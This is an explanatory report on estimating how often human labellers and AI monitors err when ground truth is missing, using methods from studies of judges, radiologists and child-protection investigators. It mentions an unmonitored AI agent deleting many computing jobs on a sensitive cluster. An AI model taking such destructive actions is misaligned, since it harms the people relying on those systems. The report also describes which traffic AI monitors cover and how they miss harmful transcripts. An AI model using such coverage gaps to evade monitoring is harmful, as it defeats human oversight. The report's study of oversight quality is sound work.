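# Estimating the error rates of human labellers and AI monitors without ground truth

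## What labeller and monitor errors are, and why they go unmeasured

Labellers and monitors make judgments that guide how modern AI systems are trained and used. Labellers are people whom developers pay to judge AI outputs, for instance by choosing the better of two responses, and the developers train their models on those choices. Monitors are automated systems, often language models themselves, that read AI activity and flag what looks harmful or forbidden. Both make mistakes. Counting these mistakes requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case as distinct from anyone's decision about it, and for most cases nobody has it.

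Economists have studied the same problem in older professions. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray as clear may never learn that the patient had pneumonia. A judge who jails a defendant before trial cannot find out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble, and a child-protection investigator who places a child in foster care does not see how the child would have fared at home. But many hospitals, courts and agencies assign cases by rotation, shift or queue, so each decision-maker gets the same mix of cases on average. This quasi-random assignment makes comparisons between decision-makers informative even when nobody knows which decisions were wrong. How informative such comparisons would be for labellers and monitors depends on what their errors are and which of those errors come to light.

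### Who decides what, and who checks

In preference labelling, a labeller sees a prompt with two responses from a model and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses it to score new responses while the first model goes through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentions internal models that produce preference scores for this purpose. The scoring model can learn a labeller's mistake and apply it to responses that no labeller saw.

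From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Not every exchange is a label, because most of these people could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate answers. At one minute per exchange, a thousand reviewers would need about 277 eight-hour days to read them all once.

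Monitoring has more stages. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies. An AI agent does its work, a separate model reads the transcript afterwards and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and what to do about it. There can also be filters between the model and the reviewers. At Anthropic, a second stage removes apparent false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's whole run) a week to researchers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that works during the run. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm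 was false and the work can continue.

A good deal of activity never reaches a monitor. The commentary on Anthropic's report lists the coverage by type of traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking outputs from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
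| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The share of traffic a monitor reads limits how many harmful transcripts the whole pipeline can catch. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the harmful transcripts it reads. If it reads a random quarter of the traffic, the pipeline catches at most 15% of all harmful transcripts. If it reads a random 0.2%, the pipeline catches at most about one in 800. Later filters and human reviewers can only lower these figures. The monitor's error rate is therefore different from the pipeline's, and a pipeline can miss most harmful transcripts even when its monitor is accurate.

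People do check some of these decisions, but mostly the flagged ones. Reviewers read what the monitor flagged; OpenAI's user examines the session that the monitor paused. Anthropic's search of its human-feedback traffic went the same way. The company ran a Claude model over every human turn to look for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports no reading of transcripts that the model had passed over. (The search was for misuse, too. Whether the labellers had labelled well was not its subject.)

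In one-sided checking, the truth becomes known only for flagged cases or, in other settings, only for unflagged ones. Reading flagged cases shows how many alarms were false but not how many cases were missed, and at the current scale the misses could be many. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage sweep that ended with 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, flagged for closer review. If only one in 10,000 of the rest had deserved a flag, the sweep would have missed about 47,000 transcripts. The one in 10,000 rate is invented, and the true rate can't be worked out from the number of flags.

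To test for misses, OpenAI and Anthropic build synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitor flags them. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags such a transcript but not how often the transcript passes the later filters and reaches a human. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. In a newer test, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is evidence of improvement, but this test too covers only misbehaviour that someone had already noticed, and unnoticed misbehaviour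 may well be harder to catch.

Before training, Anthropic screens its training environments for flaws that would reward cheating. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the screening found numerous problems but missed some, and that the company has not quantified how effective the screening is.

Occasionally, people discover a miss later through its consequences. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes how an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Such errors are very useful for comparing decision-makers.

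The most basic reason error rates go unmeasured is the cost of establishing the truth. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) gives two examples. In medicine, the best available truth comes from expert panels so expensive that researchers reserve them for select clinical studies. In fact-checking, professionals can assess only a small part of what crowd workers label. Organisations use decision rates instead, such as the share of applicants from each group whom a recruiter selects, because these can be calculated without knowing which decisions were correct. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to quality. If two groups differ in the share of members who qualify, perfect decisions produce unequal rates, and a recruiter can equalise the rates by interviewing weak candidates from one group.

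### Four outcomes and two ways of counting them

A flag here means any positive decision, such as a diagnosis, a foster placement or a "harmful" mark on a transcript. Each case either deserves a flag or does not, and either gets one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes: true positives (TP, deserved flags), false positives (FP, wrong flags), false negatives (FN, cases wrongly left unflagged) and true negatives (TN, cases rightly left unflagged). A choice between two responses also fits this scheme if "the left response is better" counts as the flag. However, the four outcomes only make sense where a preference has a correct answer, and some researchers doubt that preferences do.

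Let TP, FP, FN and TN stand for shares of all cases, so that together they make 100%. The flag rate P is the share of all cases that get a flag, and the prevalence S is the share that deserve one:

P = TP + FP

S = TP + FN

Now for a distinction that causes a lot of confusion. The false-positive share, FP, is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of all cases. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of undeserving cases, or FP / (1 − S). Papers use "false positive rate" for both. The true-positive rate likewise has the deserving cases as its base, TP / S, and the miss share, FN, has all cases as its base. The conditional rates combine with prevalence to give the flag rate:

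P = S × true-positive rate + (1 − S) × false-positive rate

For example, suppose monitors A and B each get a random half of 20,000 transcripts, 5% of which are actually harmful. Monitor A flags 1,000 transcripts, of which 300 are harmful and 700 are not, and misses 200 harmful ones. Monitor B flags 600, of which 200 are harmful and 400 are not, and misses 300 harmful ones.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
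|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 3% | 2% |
| False positives (FP) | 7% | 4% |
| Misses (FN) | 2% | 3% |
| True negatives (TN) | 88% | 91% |
| Flag rate (P) | 10% | 6% |
| Prevalence (S) | 5% | 5% |
| True-positive rate, TP / S | 60% | 40% |
| False-positive rate, FP / (1 − S) | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Share of flags that are right, TP / P | 30% | 33% |

The confusion matters little for false positives here, because 95% of transcripts are harmless. False positives make up 7% of all transcripts and 7.4% of harmless ones. For misses, the confusion is seriously misleading, because only 5% of transcripts are harmful. Monitor A's 200 misses are 2% of all transcripts, which sounds excellent, but 40% of the harmful ones.

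Overall accuracy is no better as a summary. Monitor A is right in 91% of cases and monitor B in 93%, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 95%. Compared with B, A raises three more wrong flags per hundred transcripts but has one fewer miss, so despite its lower accuracy, A is the better choice if a miss does more than three times the harm of a wrong flag.

In practice, a developer who checks nothing has only the flag rates, 10% and 6%. Reading every flagged transcript also gives the true and false positives, but the 200 and 300 misses remain among the 9,000 and 9,400 transcripts that no human opens. Without the misses, the developer cannot calculate the prevalence, S, or either monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates. A test on synthetic attacks might suggest a true-positive rate of 60% for monitor A. A developer who otherwise has only the flag rate then has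 one equation with two unknowns, 10% = S × 60% + (1 − S) × false-positive rate. One who has also read every flagged transcript can solve for both, with S = 3% / 60% = 5% and a false-positive rate of 7% / 95% = 7.4%. But these estimates depend on the synthetic attacks being as hard to spot as real ones. If they were easier and monitor A caught 80% of them, the same calculation would give S = 3.75% and 75 misses instead of 200.

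### What random assignment adds

Without random assignment, the two flag rates are nearly useless for comparing the monitors. Suppose two identical monitors each have a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 4%. If 10.7% of the transcripts one monitor reads are harmful, and 3.6% of those the other reads, they will flag 10% and 6% respectively, the same rates as A and B. The gap would then come entirely from the traffic. This is a realistic concern because, in the coverage list above, the monitor that reads only outputs and the monitor that also reads prompts work on different kinds of traffic.

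Random assignment removes that explanation by making S the same for everyone. It does not disclose what S is. Subtracting the second identity from the first gives P − S = FP − FN for each monitor, and when one monitor's equation is subtracted from the other's, the common S drops out:

P(A) − P(B) = [FP(A) − FP(B)] − [FN(A) − FN(B)]

In the example, this is 4 = 3 − (−1). The developer sees only the 4 and knows it must come from a difference in wrong flags, a difference in misses, or both. This gives one equation for two unknown differences, which constrains them but does not determine an error rate.

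An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, derives a related identity and applies it to models that imitate individual labellers. The true-positive rate divided by the share of flags that are right equals P / S. For monitor A that is 60% / 30% = 2, and for monitor B it is 40% / 33.3% = 1.2. S is the same for both monitors, so the ratio of these two numbers equals the ratio of the flag rates, 10 to 6, which anyone can compute without knowing any true answers. This ratio doesn't show whether A flags more because it catches more or because it is wrong more often.

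S is equal in the two halves only on average. When each half has 10,000 transcripts, chance typically makes their prevalence differ by about 0.3 percentage points, which is small compared with a 4-point gap in flag rates. With 100 transcripts each, the typical difference is about 3 points, so the comparison is hardly worth making. Rotation and queues also have to assign cases effectively at random. If the night shift gets the harder cases, its S is different and the subtraction fails.

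### Agreement is not accuracy

Checking whether two reviewers agree takes less work than finding the correct answer, but a manager who chooses reviewers by agreement can keep the less accurate pair. Suppose five of 100 transcripts are harmful. Two reviewers both mistake the same four harmful transcripts for routine maintenance and flag the same three legitimate security tests. They agree on every transcript, yet each is wrong on seven. In a second pair, each reviewer misses a different harmful transcript and wrongly flags a different harmless one. They disagree on four transcripts, but each is wrong on only two.

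Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* by modelling a label as the sum of the truth for that item, an error due to the item (an ambiguous sentence, say), an error due to the labeller's lasting traits, such as a lack of medical knowledge, and a momentary error due to something like fatigue. Subtracting one labeller's label from another's on the same item cancels the truth and the item's error, leaving only the differences in the labellers' traits and momentary errors. Disagreement can therefore expose a careless labeller, but not a mistake that the item causes everyone to make. Dong and colleagues make the same objection to pooling many people's labels to find biased ones, because when the bias is a widespread stereotype, the majority has it too.

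There are four main positions on how much of the table for monitors A and B can be rebuilt from partial records. Economists who study missed diagnoses and similar errors hold that random assignment of cases is enough to compare decision-makers, provided that the missed cases come to light later. A more cautious view is that random assignment alone gives only bounds on the error rates when the truth never comes to light. Statisticians who work with several raters' labels on the same case argue that the pattern of agreement is enough, as long as the raters' errors are independent given the truth of the case. Sceptics of all these methods argue that some checking against the truth is indispensable, because the assumptions that replace it cannot be fully tested without it.

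## Comparing decision-makers when missed cases come to light later

The equation for monitors A and B contains two unknowns, the difference in wrong flags and the difference in misses. If every missed case eventually comes to light, the developer learns the difference in misses and can use the equation to calculate the difference in wrong flags. Random assignment is then enough to compare decision-makers on both kinds of error, without a model of how they decide. One investigator may do badly because she reads the evidence poorly, and another because he fears one kind of error far more than the other. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, but ranking people by the results of their decisions doesn't require it.

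Economists studying child protection in Michigan have analysed this situation most fully. In *Reforming Rotations*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) ask whether the state could make fewer mistakes by sending different kinds of cases to different investigators. To answer that, they first have to find out which kinds of cases each investigator handles well. *Mechanism Reform* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, September 2024), one earlier version of the paper, reported smaller gains from the same data.

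### The rotation queue

A case starts with a call to the state's child-abuse hotline. A screener decides whether the call warrants an investigation. About 60% do, and the screener passes these to the office for the child's area. The office gives each case to the investigator at the top of a queue, who then moves to the back. The assignment is quasi-random because it depends on the queue rather than on the family. Baron and colleagues leave out two kinds of case that aren't assigned through the queue. Reports of sexual abuse tend to go to experienced investigators, and a new report about a recently investigated child usually goes to whoever handled the last one.

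The investigator interviews the people involved, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and, if it does, whether to recommend foster care. A supervisor and a judge have to agree, but they rarely object, so the investigator effectively decides. Michigan's guidelines call for placement when a child is in imminent danger of maltreatment at home, and otherwise for leaving the child with the family.

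A flag here is a foster placement, and it is correct if the child would be maltreated at home. If the investigator leaves the child at home, later events show whether that was a mistake. If the child goes into foster care, where the average stay in Michigan was about 17 months, the records don't show whether the placement was correct. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes, or "labels", are known only for children left at home.

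### From two observed shares to two differences

Lemma 1, the central result, compares two investigators, j and k, in the same office. For each investigator, the records give P, the share of cases that ended in placement, and FN, the share of all cases in which the investigator left the child at home and maltreatment followed.

Rotation makes the prevalence, S, the same for both:

S = TP_j + FN_j = TP_k + FN_k

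Therefore TP_j = S − FN_j and TP_k = S − FN_k. Subtracting one from the other removes S:

TP_j − TP_k = −(FN_j − FN_k)

Replacing TP_j with S − FN_j in FP_j = P_j − TP_j gives FP_j = P_j + FN_j − S, and the same holds for k. Subtracting again removes S again:

FP_j − FP_k = (P_j + FN_j) − (P_k + FN_k)

Everything on the right-hand sides is in the records. (Baron and colleagues take a slightly longer route through the true negatives. The September 2024 proof has a minus sign where a plus belongs, which they have since corrected and which never affected the result.)

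Suppose that the harm from every transcript that monitors A and B missed comes to light later. A flags 10% and misses 2%, while B flags 6% and misses 3%. The difference in wrong flags is (10 + 2) − (6 + 3) = 3 percentage points, and the difference in right flags is −(2 − 3) = 1 percentage point. Both match the full table in the previous section, although nobody has opened a flagged transcript. Similar algebra works when people check the flags instead of the misses, as they do with most monitors.

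In an example from *Reforming Rotations*, one investigator places 2% of children and misses 9%, and a colleague places 3% and misses 8%. Both pairs add up to 11%, so the two investigators wrongly place the same share of children. The colleague places one more child per hundred and misses one fewer, so the extra placements are, on balance, correct.

The levels stay unknown. For the two monitors, S cannot be below 3%, because B missed that many harmful transcripts. It cannot be above 9% either, because every harmful transcript B received is among the 6% it flagged or the 3% it missed. Any value in between fits the records:

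| | If S = 3% | If S = 5% | If S = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags, A | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Wrong flags, B | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Right flags, A | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Right flags, B | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Share of A's flags that are right | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Share of B's flags that are right | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The gaps of 3 points and 1 point hold in every column. A also has the higher true-positive rate and the higher false-positive rate in every column, because both monitors' rates have the same denominators. But the lemma does not show whose alarms are more often right. A's alarms are more often right if S is below 4.5%, and B's are if it is above. The lemma also does not show whether either monitor is any good, since B might be flagging only harmless transcripts or only harmful ones. Finding S requires a further assumption, such as that one can extrapolate from investigators who place almost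 nobody.

### Weighing one error against the other

A raises more wrong flags than B and misses less, so a ranking needs weights. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrong placement, c_FN the cost of a miss and c_TP the cost of a right placement, each measured against rightly leaving a child at home. Multiplying the differences from the lemma by these costs and adding them up gives the difference in average cost per case:

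cost_j − cost_k = c_FP × (P_j − P_k) + (c_FP + c_FN − c_TP) × (FN_j − FN_k)

Baron and colleagues therefore give each investigator a performance score, where lower is better:

score_j = c_FP × P_j + (c_FP + c_FN − c_TP) × FN_j

The weight on misses includes the cost of a wrong placement because, at a fixed placement rate, each additional missed child means that one more placement goes to a child who didn't need it instead of to one who did.

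For Michigan, the researchers set c_FP at 1, c_FN at 0.25 and c_TP at 0, which makes the score P + 1.25 × FN. Lower scores are better, so monitor B (9.75) beats monitor A (12.5) on those weights. If a miss did five times the harm of a wrong flag, the score would be P + 6 × FN, and A (22) would beat B (24).

The evidence for the value of 0.25 is weak. Michigan's investigators placed 3.2% of children, while 16.4% of the children left at home faced another investigation within six months. Baron and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the agency may mind misses less than wrong placements, but investigators who couldn't tell which children were at risk might also place few of them. The researchers say the choice of weights belongs to the agency, and report that the ranking of investigators hardly changes when c_FN is 0.12 or 0.5. Both alternatives treat a missed case of maltreatment as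 at most half as bad as a needless placement. Anyone who thinks it worse to leave a child in an abusive home than to remove one needlessly would want a weight above 1, which these checks do not cover.

### What the Michigan records show

The data cover 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators of 261,021 children between 2008 and 2016. The researchers count a case as missed if a child left at home is investigated again within six months. They dropped investigators with fewer than 200 cases because their rates would be too noisy, and this alone removed 152,686 investigations. The results therefore describe fairly experienced staff and probably leave out people who quit in their first months.

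The remaining rates are still noisy. Over 300 cases, an investigator who truly misses 16% of cases will typically have a measured rate about two percentage points too high or too low by chance, so a ranking based on these rates would partly reflect luck. To guard against this, Baron and colleagues randomly split each investigator's cases into two halves, estimate the scores on one half and test them on the other. They also pull each estimate towards the average to reduce the noise.

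Investigators who scored one standard deviation better than their office's average in the first half also did better in the second, with 1.1 percentage points fewer misses and 1.6 percentage points fewer wrong placements. That is 7% fewer misses and 70% fewer wrong placements. The second figure is so large because wrong placements are rare, at about 2.3% of cases on the researchers' estimate. If investigators differed only in how readily they place children, those with fewer wrong placements would have more misses. The better scorers had fewer of both, so this cannot be the only difference between them.

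Investigators also seem to specialise. The researchers trained a model to predict which children would face another investigation, and classed the riskiest quarter of cases as high-risk. Investigators who were one standard deviation better suited to high-risk cases had 2.0 points fewer misses and 2.3 points fewer wrong placements on those cases. On low-risk cases, the estimated differences are small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the paper describes these investigators as worse.

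If investigators are good at different things, an agency can gain by trading cases between them. In the proposed scheme, each investigator starts with an equal share of high-risk and low-risk cases, and can either keep it or swap one kind for the other at a personal exchange rate. The agency sets each rate to encourage investigators to take the cases they handle well. The option to keep the original share matters because high-risk cases are a burden and the agency struggles to keep staff. In a survey for the 2026 version, investigators said they would, on average, trade one high-risk case for about 3.6 low-risk ones.

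The simulated gains have grown from version to version:

| Version | Investigations | Investigators | Wrong placements | Misses | All placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 278,089 | 783 | −10% | −1% | −1% |
| September 2024 | 322,758 | 908 | −10.7% | −1.2% | −1.7% |
| March 2026 | 322,758 | 908 | −13.9% | −1.5% | −2.6% |

Baron and colleagues enlarged their sample in the first revision. Between the second and third rows, the sample size stayed the same but the assumption about preferences changed. In September 2024 the researchers assumed that a high-risk case was as burdensome as one to two low-risk cases, with every value in that range equally likely. In 2026 they used the survey answers instead. If the agency knew each investigator's preferences, the simulated fall in wrong placements would be 39%.

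The 2026 simulation has 755 fewer misses, 262 fewer placements and 1,017 fewer wrong placements. The third number is the sum of the first two, as the lemma requires. Nobody observed wrong placements, so the researchers needed an outside estimate of how many there were to express the fall in them as 13.9%. The simulation also assumes that an investigator who does well with a normal share of high-risk cases will do just as well with more of them.

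### Testing the assumptions

The lemma depends on S being the same for both investigators. If j's cases are worse than k's, the calculation overstates j's wrong flags relative to k's by S_j − S_k and understates j's right flags by the same amount. If j's caseload has one more child per hundred who should be placed, j's rate of wrong flags will look one percentage point too high relative to k's, and j's rate of right flags one point too low. That error is large compared with the 1.6 points of wrong placements associated with one standard deviation in the score.

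Baron and colleagues cite earlier Michigan studies, including *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that the rotation works as described. Within a zip code and year, the recorded traits of the child and the allegation do not jointly predict how readily the assigned investigator places children. Adjusting the scores for those traits also leaves the order of investigators almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.977. These results suggest that recorded traits do not distort the comparison, but they cannot rule out a supervisor giving difficult families to a trusted colleague because of something he heard on the telephone. Splitting the sample would not fix this, because the difficult families would appear in both halves.

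On its own, rotation also supports comparisons only between people who draw cases from the same queue. To compare all 908 investigators with one another, the researchers must assume that a given place and year shifts everyone's placement and miss rates by the same amount.

The second requirement is that investigators affect what happens to a child only through the placement decision, but they also refer parents to food pantries, parenting classes or treatment for addiction. Suppose one investigator's referrals prevent maltreatment in one case per hundred. She would place the same children but have one fewer miss per hundred cases, and anyone applying the lemma would wrongly conclude that she had made one more correct placement and one fewer wrong one. An agency might be content to reward her anyway, but it would mistake the effect of her referrals for skill at deciding placements. Earlier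 studies in Michigan found that these services have little effect on later maltreatment, so a large error of this kind is unlikely there.

The measure of maltreatment is the weakest part of the study. It counts new investigations, which require somebody to call the hotline and a screener to pass the call on, so it misses harm that nobody reports. The researchers had a good reason to use it instead of confirmed findings of maltreatment. The original investigator may get the new case and would then be judging whether her own earlier decision was a mistake, but she has no say in whether a new investigation is opened.

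Baron and colleagues repeated the simulation with confirmed findings and with shorter windows of one to five months. Wrong placements fell by 6% to 14%, depending on the variant, and misses fell in every variant. But no window was longer than six months, so a child who would have come to harm in the eighth month still counts as wrongly placed. All the variants also start from a call to the hotline.

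Redefining the target would avoid the problem. If a deserving case is defined as one that would lead to a new investigation within six months, the measure is perfect by definition and the lemma holds exactly. But "wrong placement" then means something weaker than most readers will assume. The guidelines refer to imminent danger, and a second report of poor supervision may fall well short of that. The lemma also extends to outcomes with several grades, so an agency with good medical records could count serious injuries separately from minor neglect.

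### When only some misses come to light

Let r be the share of an investigator's misses that come to light. The records then contain r × FN in place of FN. If r is the same for everyone, the lemma gives

apparent difference in right flags = r × true difference

apparent difference in wrong flags = true difference − (1 − r) × (FN_j − FN_k)

The estimated gap in right flags is too small but has the correct sign. The estimated gap in wrong flags is biased in favour of whichever decision-maker misses more. For example, if half of each monitor's misses surface, the developer sees misses of 1% for A and 1.5% for B. A's lead in right flags then appears to be 0.5 points instead of 1, and its excess of wrong flags appears to be 3.5 points instead of 3.

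When two decision-makers have similar rates of wrong flags, counting only the misses that surface can reverse their order. The earlier investigator, who places 2% of children and misses 9%, can be compared with a second who places 3% and misses 7.5%. The second's rate of wrong placements is half a percentage point lower, but if only half of each investigator's misses surface, it appears a quarter of a point higher.

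Unequal discovery rates distort the comparison more. Suppose 80% of A's misses come to light but only 40% of B's. The developer sees misses of 1.6% for A and 1.2% for B, and concludes that A has 4.4 points more wrong flags and 0.4 points fewer right ones. A looks worse on both counts, though it actually catches more harmful transcripts than B. The estimated difference in right flags has the wrong sign whenever A's misses are more than one and a half times as likely to come to light as B's.

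The margin in Michigan is much narrower, because investigators miss large and similar shares of cases. A difference of five percentage points in how often misses are discovered can hide a one-point difference in performance. If one investigator misses 16% of cases and 75% of those misses surface, the recorded share is 12%. It is also 12% for an investigator who misses 15% of cases and has 80% of those misses surface.

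Uneven reporting does not always bias these comparisons. Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, find that schools differ in their skill at spotting high-risk cases and in their readiness to report, and that some high-risk cases go unreported. The rotation spreads each school's pupils over all the investigators who serve the area, so a school that reports poorly lowers r for all of them without favouring any.

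Even a perfect rotation does not average out differences that come from the investigators themselves. An investigator who refers many families to services brings them into contact with more professionals, some of whom must by law report suspicions, so more of her misses may surface. The kind of case missed also matters, because neglect that neighbours can see will soon prompt another hotline call, while well-hidden abuse may never do so. Two investigators with the same number of misses could therefore have quite different records. Monitors present the same difficulty if employees notice only the obvious misbehaviour of AI agents, as GovAI remarks they may.

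New investigations also overcount. About 74% of Michigan's investigations in these years ended without a finding of maltreatment, so many of the apparent misses may concern children who were safe. If a share q of the safe children left at home face a new investigation anyway, the apparent difference in misses becomes

(r − q) × (FN_j − FN_k) − q × (P_j − P_k)

With r at 80% and q at 10%, the true gap in misses shrinks to 70%. The last term makes strict investigators look better, because they leave fewer safe children at home who could be wrongly counted as missed cases. This effect is small in Michigan, where a one-point difference in placement rates would shift the comparison by a tenth of a point, but it would matter more where decision-makers flag a third or half of all cases.

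## Estimating absolute error rates and separating skill from strictness

If every miss is eventually discovered, a developer can work out how much monitors A and B differ in each kind of error, but can't fill in the whole table for either monitor without knowing S, the share of transcripts that are actually harmful. Economists estimate S by bounding it, by extrapolating from people who flag very few cases, or by modelling how people decide. Bounds need the weakest assumptions but give the least precise answers. Models of how people decide give a single figure, and also help determine whether someone who flags a lot is strict or bad at telling cases apart.

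### Bounds on the prevalence

Monitor B's record alone put S between 3%, its miss share, and 9%, its miss share and flag rate added together. Every other decision-maker's record gives a range in the same way, and because random assignment gives everyone the same S, all the limits apply at once:

largest FN_j ≤ S ≤ smallest (FN_j + P_j)

Monitor A's record puts S between 2% and 12%. B's range lies inside that one, so A's record adds nothing. Each range is as wide as the monitor's flag rate, so the monitor that flags least tends to be the most informative. A third monitor that flagged 1% of transcripts and missed harm in another 4.6% would narrow S to between 4.6% and 5.6%, no matter how poorly it detected harm.

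The limits can also contradict each other. If one monitor misses 7% while another flags 4% and misses 2%, S would have to be at least 7% and at most 6%. Unless this is due to chance, either the monitors received different mixes of transcripts or the records of misses are wrong.

Chance matters more with more decision-makers, because the largest miss share among thousands of people partly reflects bad luck. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, sorted 3,199 radiologists into ten groups by how often they diagnosed pneumonia. They applied the limits to the group averages, which removes much of the effect of chance, and put the prevalence of pneumonia between 1.5% and 7.4% among X-rays of at-risk patients.

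### Extrapolating to someone who flags nobody

If a decision-maker flagged nobody, their miss share would equal S, and the range would shrink to a point. Such people are rare, but one can draw a line through the records of other decision-makers and see what miss share it gives at a flag rate of zero.

For monitors A and B, the line gives an estimate of 4.5% for S, and the true value is 5%. A flags four more transcripts per hundred than B and misses one fewer, so each flag removed adds a quarter of a miss. Removing B's six flags as well would add one and a half misses to its three. The estimate is too low because extending the line counts a quarter of B's flags as right, the same share as for A's extra flags, but two of B's six are right. A monitor that flags few transcripts flags the most blatant cases first, so its first flags are right more often than its later ones, and the true curve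 gets steeper as the number of flags approaches zero.

A straight line can overshoot only if A and B differ in how well they rank transcripts. For example, if B were a worse monitor that missed 4% at the same flag rate, the line would reach zero flags at 7%.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) extrapolates in this way for New York City, where a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the defendant stays free until trial. A flag here is a detention, and a miss is a released defendant who then fails to appear in court or is arrested again. The study covers 595,186 cases between 2008 and 2013, handled by 268 judges who worked rotating shifts and released 73% of defendants. It tests whether judges treat Black and white defendants alike when the two would behave alike, which requires S for each group.

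They plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the curve to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. (For monitors A and B, dividing the misses by the unflagged transcripts before drawing the line gives 4.6% instead of 4.5%.) They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a local linear fit, which gives most weight to the judges with the highest release rates. The table also gives the error rates that each S implies for Black defendants, calculated from the average release and misconduct rates before adjustment for court and time.

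| Method | S, white defendants | S, Black defendants | True-positive rate, Black defendants | False-positive rate, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible S | 20.4% | 23.1% | 0% | 39.7% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 41.4% | 23.4% |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 42.3% | 22.7% |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 47.0% | 17.7% |
| Highest possible S | 43.7% | 53.6% | 56.9% | 0% |

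The extrapolations are far more informative than these bounds, but depending on which one is used, judges detain about 18% or 23% of the Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. The main finding holds either way. Judges released White defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants, and between 4.2 and 5.4 points of that gap remained when Arnold and colleagues compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

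They also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could calculate for every defendant: misconduct predicted from recorded traits such as criminal history. They extrapolated from the predictions for released defendants and compared the result with the average prediction for all defendants, including those detained. The figures were close. With the local linear fit, the 95% confidence interval contained the actual average prediction for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is good evidence that the extrapolation works for recorded traits, but judges may also react to things that never enter the record, which this test can't cover.

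A straight line is exactly right in a simple case that the researchers describe, where risk rises evenly from the safest defendant to the riskiest in each judge's ranking and skill is unrelated to leniency. An even rise seems more plausible for bail, where perhaps 40% of defendants would misbehave, than for the transcripts a monitor reviews, where nearly all the risk may be in the riskiest few per cent.

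The choice of curve matters less when the extrapolation is short. Michigan's investigators place so few children in foster care that extrapolating to a placement rate of zero is a short step. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron and colleagues studied hotline screeners and investigators together, extrapolating from screeners whose calls hardly ever ended in placement and from investigators who hardly ever placed a child. Calls about Black children ended in placement 55% more often than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of that gap, which a study of investigators alone would have missed.

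Estimating S also showed which placements accounted for the gap. Among children who would have faced a new investigation if left at home, about 8% of calls about Black children and 4% of calls about white children led to placement. The difference among other children was small and statistically insignificant. The disparity was therefore mostly in the true-positive rate, and Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes.

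### Equal skill and the slope test

Suppose a radiologist ranks X-rays from most to least suspicious and diagnoses pneumonia in all those above a cutoff. If she lowers the cutoff, she catches more pneumonia but wrongly diagnoses more people. Plotting her true-positive rate against her false-positive rate at every possible cutoff gives her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where she diagnoses nobody to the corner where she diagnoses everybody, and guessing would put her on the diagonal between them. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve. Strictness, which economists usually call preferences, determines her point on the curve.

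Monitor A has a false-positive rate of 7.4% and a true-positive rate of 60%, while monitor B has rates of 4.2% and 40%. One ROC curve can pass through both points, so A may be stricter than B but equally skilled.

Placing the points requires S, but a test for equal skill doesn't. On a single curve, flagging more cases can't increase the misses, and each extra flag can catch at most one case that would otherwise be a miss. Two equally skilled decision-makers who receive the same mix of cases must therefore satisfy

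−1 ≤ (FN_j − FN_k) / (P_j − P_k) ≤ 0

For A and B the slope is (2 − 3) / (10 − 6) = −0.25, so the records are compatible with equal skill. Strictness alone can't produce a slope above 0, where whoever flags more makes more errors of both kinds, or a slope below −1, where whoever flags more makes fewer of both.

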